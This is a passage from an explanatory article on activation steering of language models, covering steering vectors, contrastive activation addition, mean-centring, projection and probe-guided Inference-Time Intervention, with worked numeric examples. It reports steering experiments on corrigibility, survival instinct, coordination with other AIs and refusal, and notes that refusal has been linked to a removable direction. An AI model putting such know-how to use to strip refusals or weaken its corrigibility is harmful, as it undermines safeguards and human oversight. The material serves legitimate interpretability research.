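# Activation steering of language models: how added vectors, probes and masks work, and how they compare

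## What is activation steering, and what part of the model does it change?

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving text and producing the next word. Altering these numbers at a suitable place can shift the tone or topic of the output, or how the model behaves. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), writing style and choice of language among the things researchers have steered.

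Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued the opening "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without the addition and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with it.

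### From token to prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that have the same structure but different weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. The embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 1,600 in GPT-2-XL. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

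Each layer usually makes two additions. The attention heads go first. A head gives every token up to the current one a weight, mixes information from those tokens in proportion, and produces an output vector of its own. A layer has many heads, and the sum of their outputs goes into the residual stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP, goes second and works on each token separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the current residual stream, and that number multiplies a fixed output vector that belongs to the neuron. The block adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream. If h is the residual stream when it enters the layer, then

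a = h + Attention(h and the earlier tokens' streams)

h_next = a + MLP(a)

Most models also rescale the vector to a standard size before each block reads it. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

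An edit can enter anywhere along this path: at the embedding, at one attention head's output, at one neuron's activation, at the full output of an attention or MLP block, or in the residual stream between layers. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tried the embedding, the outputs of both blocks and the point just before the final scoring step. The location determines how much of a layer's computation the edit can affect. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, found that the MLP's output in a Llama model had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the layer's output. An edit confined to the MLP misses what arrives through attention or the residual stream, so they prefer to edit the residual stream after the layer has finished. But if a few heads or neurons carry a behaviour, editing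 only those should in principle disturb the model's other behaviour less.

Steering methods also differ in which tokens they edit. Turner and colleagues add their vector at a few positions in the prompt. Inference-Time Intervention, a method Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023 to make models more truthful, adds its vectors at every position.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that an added vector stays in the residual stream's running sum but also alters the input to every later block, which changes what those blocks add. The MLPs and rescaling steps are non-linear, and attention brings in information from other tokens, so no simple formula predicts the knock-on changes that reach the last layer along with the vector. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work, and where it does work, we know this from experiments.

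### Vectors, masks and gates

Write x for the activation at the chosen site and x' for the activation that the rest of the network receives. Every steering method then fits

x' = x + f(x)

Any edit can be written as the old value plus some difference, so this scheme is only a notation. It is useful because methods differ in how f depends on x. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) uses the same scheme.

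The simplest f is a constant, f(x) = c·v, which adds the same vector to the activation at every edited token. Here v is the steering vector and c is a coefficient. The size of c sets the strength of the edit, and its sign sets whether the edit pushes towards a behaviour or away from it. For example, if the activation is x = (2, −1, 4), with v = (1, 0, −1) and c = 2, then the edited activation is x' = (4, −1, 2).

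A mask rescales selected entries of x using f(x) = c·(m ⊙ x), where m is a list of ones and zeros and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. With the same x, m = (0, 0, 1) and c = 0.5, the result is x' = (2, −1, 6). A coefficient of −1 sets the selected entries to zero, and a coefficient of 1 doubles them. A mask can't change an entry that is already zero, whereas an added vector can introduce a topic that isn't in the text. When the mask selects whole attention heads, each one or zero applies to all the numbers in a head's output.

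A gate makes the edit conditional by setting f(x) = g(x)·c·v, where g(x) is a number computed from the activation x. A hard gate returns 0 or 1, which turns the edit off or on, while a soft gate returns a value in between. *FineSteer* (2026) allows both kinds and also computes a new vector for each query, so its f depends on x through both the gate and the vector.

Some methods do not fit into just one of these categories. One common form is linear, f(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A reads and writes only a few directions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods, including one that rotates the activation towards a target direction without changing its length.

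### Form and estimator

The form of an intervention is its mathematical shape, such as "add a constant vector". The estimator is the procedure that finds the numbers to put into that shape. Very different estimators can supply the numbers for the same form. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction between identifying how the model represents a concept and applying a "steering function" that uses the result.

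*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows how much the estimator, the method used to compute the steering vector, matters by itself. Im and Li added a constant vector to the residual stream at layer 13 of Llama-7B-Chat in every test and varied only how they computed it. The first method took the average difference between activations on positive and negative examples. The second used the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two apart. The other two applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, to either the differences or the raw activations. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the average difference, 82% with the classifier weights, and 68% and 62% with the two principal-component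 vectors. On questions about self-awareness, the average difference reached 80%, and none of the others exceeded 36%.

I would not read all of that gap as better direction-finding.

The principal-component vectors had length one and the largest available multiplier was 3, while the average difference kept its original length, so the vectors from some estimators may simply have changed the activations less.

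Published comparisons are often much less controlled than this. For example, activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, and Inference-Time Intervention both add constant vectors, but they differ in other ways. Activation addition subtracts one prompt's activations from another's and edits the residual stream. Inference-Time Intervention trains probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations), uses them to choose which attention heads to edit, and needs dozens of examples. If one method beats the other, the cause could be how the vector is computed, where in the model it is added, the token positions or the amount of data. For Inference-Time Intervention, Im and Li tested only the classifier, moved to the residual stream, so their result doesn't show how well the original method works at the attention heads.

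The usual groupings can also hide the distinction. Yang and colleagues sort methods largely by whether they need optimisation, which separates a difference-of-means vector from one trained by gradient descent, although the two have the same form. The terminology adds to the confusion. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), "steering vector" means the whole intervention, "steering direction" means the vector, and "steering factor" means the coefficient.

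### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the standard explanation for why adding a vector has a sensible effect. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, informally describe it as the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in a space of activations. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguishes two properties that make a representation linear.

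Intensity as scaling means that a stronger presence of a concept shows up as a longer vector along the same direction. Composition as addition means that when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their separate vectors. Together they give

x ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

where each d is a concept's direction and each s is how strongly the concept is present. The familiar illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

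Steering with a constant vector relies on both properties. If scaling holds, a larger coefficient gives more of the concept, and if addition holds, a researcher can add one concept without changing the others. A concept can have both properties without occupying a single direction. Olah's definition also includes concepts spread over several dimensions, such as the days of the week, where midnight on Tuesday lies somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday.

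*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the hypothesis differently, into the claim that a model stores features linearly and the claim that a linear function can read them out. Probes depend on the second claim.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations the model computes from them. Ostermann and colleagues compare the weights to a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the terrain, a prompt picks a different starting point, and steering deflects the path across it.

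Prompting needs no training and no access to the model's internals, and deleting the prompt undoes it. But its results can depend heavily on phrasing, and Yang and colleagues point out that it has no explicit mechanism for gradually adjusting the strength of a behaviour. Full fine-tuning needs data, computing power for training and storage for a new set of weights, and undoing it means returning to a saved copy of the old ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights, needs far fewer resources, and a user can detach the add-on. Steering needs access to the activations, which rules out most models that a company offers only through a text interface. It also needs a vector, and finding one may take as little as two prompts or as much as a training run. Setting the vector's coefficient to zero undoes the steering immediately.

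Low memory and compute use is a weak reason to choose steering over prompting, though people often recommend steering for it. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) estimates that for a model with 7 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory that the model uses for its context, while a steering vector takes up roughly 0.02%. The extra computation for the prompt is also small, well under 1% at that length. The better reasons for steering, if they hold up, are that its strength can be adjusted and that it acts directly on what the model computes.

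Some activation edits can have the same effect as fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues describe their added vectors as "virtual bias terms". A bias is a weight that adds a constant, so a vector applied at every token could be built into the model permanently and give the same outputs. Adila and colleagues extend the comparison to edits that depend on the input. For small changes, an edit before the MLP can imitate fine-tuning of the weights that compute the neurons' activations, but it can't imitate changes to the neurons' output vectors. An edit after the MLP can account for those changes.

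A linear edit after a layer still doesn't fully match fine-tuning the layer's weights. In a simplified model, a layer with input x outputs x + W·F(x), where F(x) holds the neurons' activations and W their output vectors. Fine-tuning W changes only the second term, while a linear edit after the layer acts on the sum and so changes both terms together. Each can therefore produce functions that the other cannot.

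### Origins and main families

The idea is older than large language models. Researchers working on image generators had shifted activations along a direction that corresponds to smiling, and in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single "sentiment neuron" and controlled the sentiment of generated text by fixing its value. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues brought the term "steering vector" to a frozen language model. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector that maximised the model's probability of producing it. This gave very precise control, but each vector needed its own optimisation. In 2023, Turner and colleagues dropped the optimisation and instead took the difference between the activations for two prompts. Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed "representation engineering", a broader programme for reading and controlling concepts inside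 models. One of its methods, as Im and Li describe it, takes the first principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples.

The families of methods that grew from this work differ in the form of the change, how it is estimated and where in the model it is applied, and many methods combine elements of more than one family. The directions in the last row come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary.

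| Family | Form, f(x) | Estimator | Usual site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from contrasting examples | Constant: c·v | Difference between activations on positive and negative examples | Residual stream, often one middle layer |
| Probe-placed interventions | Constant: c·v at each chosen component | Classifiers that select components and may also supply v | Attention heads |
| Masks | Rescaling: c·(m ⊙ x) | A score for how well each component separates positive from negative examples | Heads, neurons or single coordinates |
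| Gates | Conditional: g(x)·c·v | A threshold or trained function for g, and any of the other estimators for v | Residual stream, at one layer or many |
| Trained directions | Constant, or a low-rank linear function of x | Gradient descent on a training objective, with the model's weights frozen | Residual stream or block outputs |
| Dictionary features | Constant: c·d, with d a feature's direction | A sparse autoencoder, followed by the choice of a feature | Wherever the autoencoder was trained, often the residual stream |

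## How do contrasting examples become a steering vector?

The first family in the table computes its vector from contrast pairs. A researcher writes pairs of texts in which one shows a behaviour, the other shows its opposite, and everything else matches. The researcher runs each text through the model and records the activation at one layer and one token position. In each pair, the activation for the opposite behaviour is subtracted from the activation for the behaviour, and the average of these differences is the steering vector. To steer the model, the researcher multiplies the vector by a coefficient and adds it to the model's activations, usually at the same layer, while the model generates text. The method needs only ordinary runs of the model and no training.

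Suppose, for example, that the residual stream held only four numbers and the researcher had two pairs:

| | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (1.0, 2.0, 0.4, 1.0) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 1.5, −0.1, 0.9) |
| Pair 2 | (0.6, 1.6, 0.2, 1.4) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 1.5, −0.1, 0.9) |

The average difference is D = (0.2, 1.5, −0.1, 0.9). For a new activation x = (1.0, −0.4, 2.0, 0.5), a coefficient of 2 gives

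x + 2D = (1.4, 2.6, 1.8, 2.3)

Subtracting the average of the negatives from the average of the positives gives the same D, which is why people call it a difference of means. D therefore doesn't depend on which positive goes with which negative. Writing the texts in pairs still helps because it keeps the two groups alike in other respects.

### One pair: activation addition

Activation addition uses a single pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt with spaces so that both have the same number of tokens, record the activations entering the chosen layer, and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each token position. This gives one vector per position, and they add these vectors in order to the activations at the start of the user's prompt.

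Steering can depend on the negative prompt. With a "Love" vector that didn't subtract "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with more insults. The activation for "Love" presumably contains a lot that has nothing to do with affection, and "Hate" shares much of it, so subtracting "Hate" removes the shared part. For some topics, a blank prompt provides enough contrast. With "weddings" minus a blank prompt, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

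Turner and colleagues also tried "Love" minus "Hate" on film reviews, which the model had to continue with the opposite sentiment. OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, turned negative reviews positive 56% of the time with steering and 45% without. It turned positive reviews negative 43% of the time with steering and 18% without.

A vector made from one pair of prompts also reflects any quirks of those two prompts. Several vectors that worked on GPT-2-XL, including one for anger, failed on the larger Llama-13B. The showcased completions also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Turner and colleagues chose the most compelling of three completions for each example.

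### Many pairs: contrastive activation addition

The obvious remedy is to average over more pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Later papers usually call the method CAA and often cite the paper as Rimsky et al., after the first author's former name.

Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. For instance, a question about corrigibility asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. The two copies differ only in the token for the answer letter, and Panickssery and colleagues record the activation at that token. To check that a single letter can carry information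 about corrigibility, they let the model continue after it. The model typically went on to justify the answer as if it had given that answer itself.

They built vectors for seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and added them at every position after the user's prompt. They tested each vector on 50 held-out questions in the same format, and on open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the results with the vector subtracted (coefficient −1), left out (0) and added (1).

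| Behaviour | Probability of the matching answer, 13B | Score for written answers, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
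| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The survival-instinct row has a confusing label, because the grading instructions give high scores to answers that accept being switched off.

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours on the multiple-choice test, which is true if one compares adding the vector with subtracting it. The results are less consistent when compared with the unsteered model. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer in both models, though a shift of 0.03 means little with 50 questions. Success in one format is also weak evidence of success in the other. In written answers, the sycophancy vector did raise sycophancy, while the refusal vector, which worked well on multiple choice, did almost nothing.

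A steering vector can add to the effect of an instruction. In the 13B model, a system prompt telling the model to be corrigible raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.79. The vector alone raised it to 0.83, and the two together to 0.93.

### What averaging cancels and what it keeps

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, split an activation into three parts, which makes it easy to see what the recipe does. For example number i,

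xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction of the behaviour, αᵢ is how strongly example i shows it, b is an offset that all the model's activations share, and vᵢ is the part specific to that example. Averaging many examples shrinks the vᵢ terms towards zero, provided that they are independent and point in no particular direction overall. Averaging leaves b unchanged, but subtracting the average of a second group removes it.

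Now suppose that every positive example is also longer, or more polite, than its negative partner. Call the trace this leaves in the activations k. The difference of means then tends to

(ᾱ₊ − ᾱ₋)f + k

where ᾱ₊ and ᾱ₋ are the average strengths of the behaviour in the two groups. More examples will not help, since k appears in all of them. The vector steers towards length or politeness as well as the intended behaviour, and nothing in the arithmetic can tell the parts apart.

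The answer letters in CAA are a potential confound of this kind. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour. The differences between the letters cancel if "A" is the positive answer in half the questions, but if it is positive in 70% of them, the vector keeps 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the difference between "A" and "B".

Unless it is subtracted, the offset b can hide the differences between sets of examples. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, without subtracting anything, and looked up which words each average pointed to most strongly. All three gave the same list, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the model's average activation on a sample of general training text, a step they call mean-centring, the fantasy vector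 pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector to "victorious" and "triumph".

Mean-centring also improved vectors that trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, but centring did not help at every layer.

Mean-centring doesn't need an opposite, so it suits concepts like "fantasy" that have none. But general text differs from any particular dataset in more than the target concept. Jorgensen and colleagues, for example, steered with "loving" passages written by GPT-3.5, and a vector made this way will contain GPT-3.5's style as well as the affection. Subtracting a matched opposite, where one is available, should remove more of these unrelated features.

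### Building better contrasts

Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, and for some targets it is hard to know what to write. A sycophantic answer can be paired with an honest one, but the word "bank" has no obvious opposite. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) automate the job in *AutoLexSteer* with clue lists borrowed from the game of hangman. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they write two prompts that each give four clues to a hidden word. Both lists include "money" and "finance". The positive list adds "teller" and "account", which suggest a bank, while the negative list adds "bonds" and "reserve", which suggest a treasury. The shared clues keep the general subject the same, so the difference should come from the clues that separate the two words.

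GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce them to about 130:

- A word check drops lists that contain either answer or a near-synonym, and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks that the shared clues fit both words and that the others fit only one.
- A simple classifier tests whether the model's own activations distinguish the positive lists from the negative ones.
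- A final pass merges near-duplicates.

The length rule goes straight at the confound described above.

Wang and colleagues tested the vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, using sentence openings and a judge that scored each shift from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.28 where the opening already suggested the target word, 0.66 where it suggested the source word, and 0.18 where it suggested neither. The 0.66 matters most because it measures the switch from "treasury" to "bank", and it is below the judge's score for a partial shift. A vector averaged from those for several source words also worked on related words that were not used to build it.

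For comparison, they subtracted the two words' embeddings and rescaled the result to the same length as the clue-based vector. This vector scored only 0.43 on the easiest openings and damaged unrelated text far more. Turner and colleagues had run a similar test, adding the embedding difference for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, and found little effect. But they did not rescale the vector, and it may have been too small, since early activations are much shorter than later ones. The newer result is therefore better evidence that the layers in between add something the embeddings lack. It doesn't show whether automatic pairs work better than carefully handwritten ones.

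Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, works backwards from a vector to text. Akar first builds a difference-of-means vector from German and English versions of the same questions and answers. A search procedure then swaps tokens in text added to the prompt until the activations nearly match those the vector would produce. For German, the text reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly and carried over well to new prompts and other models. So at least some steering vectors move the model to a state that an input could also have reached. This result mostly helps explain existing vectors and does little to improve the contrasts used to build them. The models' abilities did limit the choice of contrast, as Akar first tried Turkish and gave it up because the models were too weak in it.

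### In what sense is the mean the best choice?

Im and Li prove that the average difference is optimal for a particular objective. Take a positive activation h₊ and its negative partner h₋, and measure how far a vector v leaves the steered negative from the positive:

L(v) = E‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖²

The gradient with respect to v is 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], where E is the average over pairs. It is zero only when v equals the mean difference, which minimizes L because L is convex. In the four-number example, the average squared error is 3.12 with no vector and 0.01 with D.

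This is the familiar fact that an average minimises squared distance, and it describes where activations land but not what the model then writes. In Im and Li's own experiments with open-ended answers, the mean difference had the largest effect on four of seven behaviours, but the classifier-based vector had the largest effect on the other three. The margin was wide for corrigibility, where the score moved by 7.58 points between subtracting and adding the classifier-based vector, against 2.28 for the mean difference.

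The objective also does not account for inputs that are already positive. Im and Li looked separately at multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model favoured the intended answer. On these questions, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points, while the classifier-based vector raised it slightly for all seven. The mean difference may push such inputs too far. For example, adding D to the first positive example above gives (1.2, 3.5, 0.3, 1.9), whose second number is far beyond that of either positive example.

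### The principal-component variant

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) collect contrasting activations in much the same way but use principal component analysis instead of averaging. For a concept such as truthfulness, they ask the model how truthful a statement is and record the activation at the last token. For a process such as lying, they give the model the same task with two opposed instructions and record activations throughout its response. They then use the first principal component of the differences between activations as their "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

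Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average before looking for variation, which is a problem for a set of well-matched differences because their average is what we want. In the example above, the two differences vary only in their first number, so the first principal component is (1, 0, 0, 0), nearly at right angles to D. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem for processes by reversing the sign of every other difference. Reversing the second difference in the example brings the average close to zero, and the first principal component then points exactly along D.

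Im and Li's formula for the method leaves out the reversal, and they report that the resulting vector was nearly perpendicular to the one separating positive from negative examples. One would expect this failure without the reversal, so their poor scores for principal components may be weaker evidence against the original method than they appear.

One advantage of principal components is that they can work with differences between unlabelled examples, because a direction of variation doesn't depend on which member of a pair is positive. For the same reason, the method doesn't determine which way along the direction is positive, so Zou and colleagues use a few labelled examples to choose the sign.

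They also describe a "contrast vector", which they found considerably stronger. To compute it, they run the current input under two opposed prompts and take the difference between the activations. Each input gets its own vector, but this requires extra computation.

### Choosing the layer, position and coefficient

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying all of them. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Im and Li also found that layer 13 worked best in the 7B model, and that steering the residual stream worked better than steering the output of the attention or MLP block. The best layer also depends on what the vector steers toward. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues got the best results for "Love" at layer 6 and for conspiracy theories at layer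 23.

A middle layer makes sense because, in the Llama models, positive and negative examples begin to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through, so earlier layers show little difference to record. If the vector is added late, few layers remain to process it. When Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vectors at other layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

Steering methods must choose which token positions to record activations from and which to add the vector to. Most record at or near the last token, by which point the model has read the whole example. They vary in where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues start at the first token of the prompt. They found that adding at later positions steers more strongly, but that changing the very last one breaks the syntax. Jorgensen and colleagues add only at the last token and still report coherent text,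 so changing it doesn't always break the syntax. CAA adds the vector at every position after the prompt.

A larger coefficient strengthens the steering but can lower text quality. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, built sentiment vectors from 100 pairs and used them to steer news summaries. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gave average sentiment scores of −0.55, −0.30, −0.08, 0.20 and 0.79. Across their models, text quality fell substantially when the coefficient was above 2 or below −2. CAA can also reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks, which is another reason to keep the coefficient small.

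The response isn't always this smooth. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, warns of isolated peaks, where one coefficient happens to work well but nearby ones do not. It therefore sets the coefficient once on separate calibration data and keeps it fixed for every later test. For CAA, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, similarly chooses the layer on validation questions, then chooses the coefficient subject to a limit on lost accuracy, and changes nothing afterwards. Across four models and seven behaviours, the gains on validation questions closely predicted the gains on new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

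A bare coefficient tells a reader very little. Jorgensen and colleagues use 60 in GPT-2 Small and 3 in Llama-2 7B, but the vectors have different lengths and so do the activations they join. Raj reports a relative strength instead,

η = ‖c·v‖ / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. In the four-number example, 2D has length 3.53 and x has length 2.33, so taking x as typical gives η ≈ 1.5. If the stream at another layer were ten times as long, the same edit would have η ≈ 0.15.

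Turner and colleagues estimate that "Anger" minus "Calm", with a coefficient of 10, is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to in GPT-2-XL, so about 90% of the next layer's input would come from the vector. The vector's length alone doesn't explain its effect, because random vectors of the same length changed the output noticeably without giving it any particular theme.

The residual stream tends to grow through the network, so the same vector is smaller relative to the stream at later layers. Panickssery and colleagues used the same coefficient at every layer, which they acknowledge could have skewed their choice of best layer. The difference in relative size may also help explain why the layer-13 vectors sometimes worked better at earlier layers.

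### Removing a direction by projection

Contrasting examples can also serve to take a concept out. Let r be a unit vector, meaning one of length 1, that points along the concept's direction. The dot product x·r measures how much of r the activation contains, and projection subtracts exactly that amount:

x' = x − (x·r)r

Suppose that r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the direction of positive sentiment and a review produces the activation x = (3, 1, 2). Then x·r = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6r from x gives x' = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08, 2) = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The new activation has a dot product of zero with r, so measuring sentiment along r at this point no longer shows whether the review was favourable. Raj notes that Arditi and colleagues (2024) have linked refusal to a direction of this kind.

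Projection removes more sentiment from a glowing review than from a bland one, whereas adding a constant vector shifts both by the same amount. Projection has no coefficient to tune, and applying it again at the same place has no further effect. Later layers can add sentiment back into the residual stream, however, so a single projection may not keep it out.

A value of zero along r may also not be neutral. Activations share an offset, so glowing reviews might average 5 along r, neutral ones 3 and hostile ones 1. Projection sets them all to 0, which is further from neutral than the hostile average. Setting every review to 3 would remove the same information and keep the activations closer to their usual range.

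## How do probes guide an intervention, and does a direction that reads a behaviour also change it?

A researcher builds a probe by fitting weights w to activations x from labelled texts, such as true and false answers, so that the score w·x is high for one label and low for the other. If the scores also separate new texts by label, the activations at that site carry information about the label.

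Steering methods use probes to choose where to intervene or to supply the steering vector. To choose where to intervene, the researcher trains a probe at every candidate site and edits the sites where the probes are most accurate. This assumes that a component that carries the information also influences the output. To supply the vector, the researcher adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to the activation. This makes the same assumption and also assumes that the best direction for reading a behaviour is effective at changing it.

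### Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known method of this family comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, probes separated true from false answers with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the model often has the right information and fails to use it. Their method has four steps:

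1. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which makes 5,918 labelled pairs of question and answer. They run every pair through the model and record each attention head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, they train a probe on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. They rank the heads by accuracy and keep the top K.
4. While the model writes, they add a vector to the output of each chosen head, at every new token.

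LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads. Probes on many of them did no better than chance, while the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

If z is the output of a chosen head, the edit is

z' = z + α·σ·θ

Here θ is a direction of length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is a coefficient that all the chosen heads share. The factor σ adapts the push to each head. With α = 15, a head whose activations spread by 0.1 along θ moves by 1.5, and a head with a spread of 0.5 moves by 7.5. A fixed matrix Q then carries each head's output into the residual stream x, so after the attention block the stream is

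a = x + Σᵢ Qᵢ(zᵢ + α·σᵢ·θᵢ)

with θᵢ = 0 for every head outside the top K. The added terms don't depend on the input, so the whole edit amounts to one constant vector per layer, which Li and colleagues can store as a bias.

The final settings were K = 48 heads and α = 15 standard deviations. The paper calls the method "minimally invasive", which is fair for the number of heads it changes (under 5%) but less so for the size of the shift, since fifteen standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range.

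Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the written answers, one for truth and one for informativeness. The main score is the product of the two, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. The results are history by now, as all three models date from 2023:

- LLaMA-7B rose from 30.5% to 43.5% when Li and colleagues built the edit from 5% of the questions. Putting example answers in the prompt did better, at 49.5%, and the two together reached 51.4%.
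- Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1% with half the questions available for building the edit.
- Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Its truthfulness alone went from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

With the same vectors and settings, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other sets of questions rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

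### Which vector, and which heads?

Li and colleagues tried several choices of θ at the chosen heads and tuned α separately for each. The table's last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on ordinary web text, which measures how far the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities and is zero when they don't change.

| Direction θ | Best α | Truthful × informative | KL divergence |
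|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The probe weights produced little more than a third of the gain from the difference of means. The standard form of Inference-Time Intervention therefore uses probes only to pick the heads, and steers with the same kind of vector as contrastive activation addition. The table doesn't compare the directions at the same level of side effects, though, because the difference of means also disturbed unrelated text more than four times as much as the probe weights did.

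They also tested the choice of heads. Editing every head gave a best combined score of 35.4%, against 42.3% for the selected heads. In a third version, they trained a single probe on the outputs of all the heads and edited the individual coordinates with the largest weights. This probe was slightly more accurate than the best single-head probe (84.4%), and the edit made 55.3% of answers truthful, more than any other version. But the KL divergence rose to 1.95, and the combined score was only 39.2%.

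These comparisons support editing a few whole heads, but they don't show that probe accuracy is a good way to choose them. Showing that would require a comparison with 48 heads drawn at random.

### Why the best direction for reading may steer badly

Suppose that an activation has just two numbers. The averages of the positive and negative examples differ by D = (2, 0.2). Within each group, the first number varies a lot, with a variance of 4, and the second hardly varies, with a variance of 0.01. The linear discriminant is the best possible classifier when both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Its weights are

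w = Σ⁻¹D

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances within the groups and the correlations between coordinates. If the two numbers are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each difference by its variance:

w = (2/4, 0.2/0.01) = (0.5, 20)

The probe points almost entirely along the second number, where the groups' averages barely differ. This makes sense for classification because the standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, so the averages are one standard deviation apart on the first number and two apart on the second. The probe labels about 87% of examples correctly, compared with 69% for a classifier that uses D as its weights.

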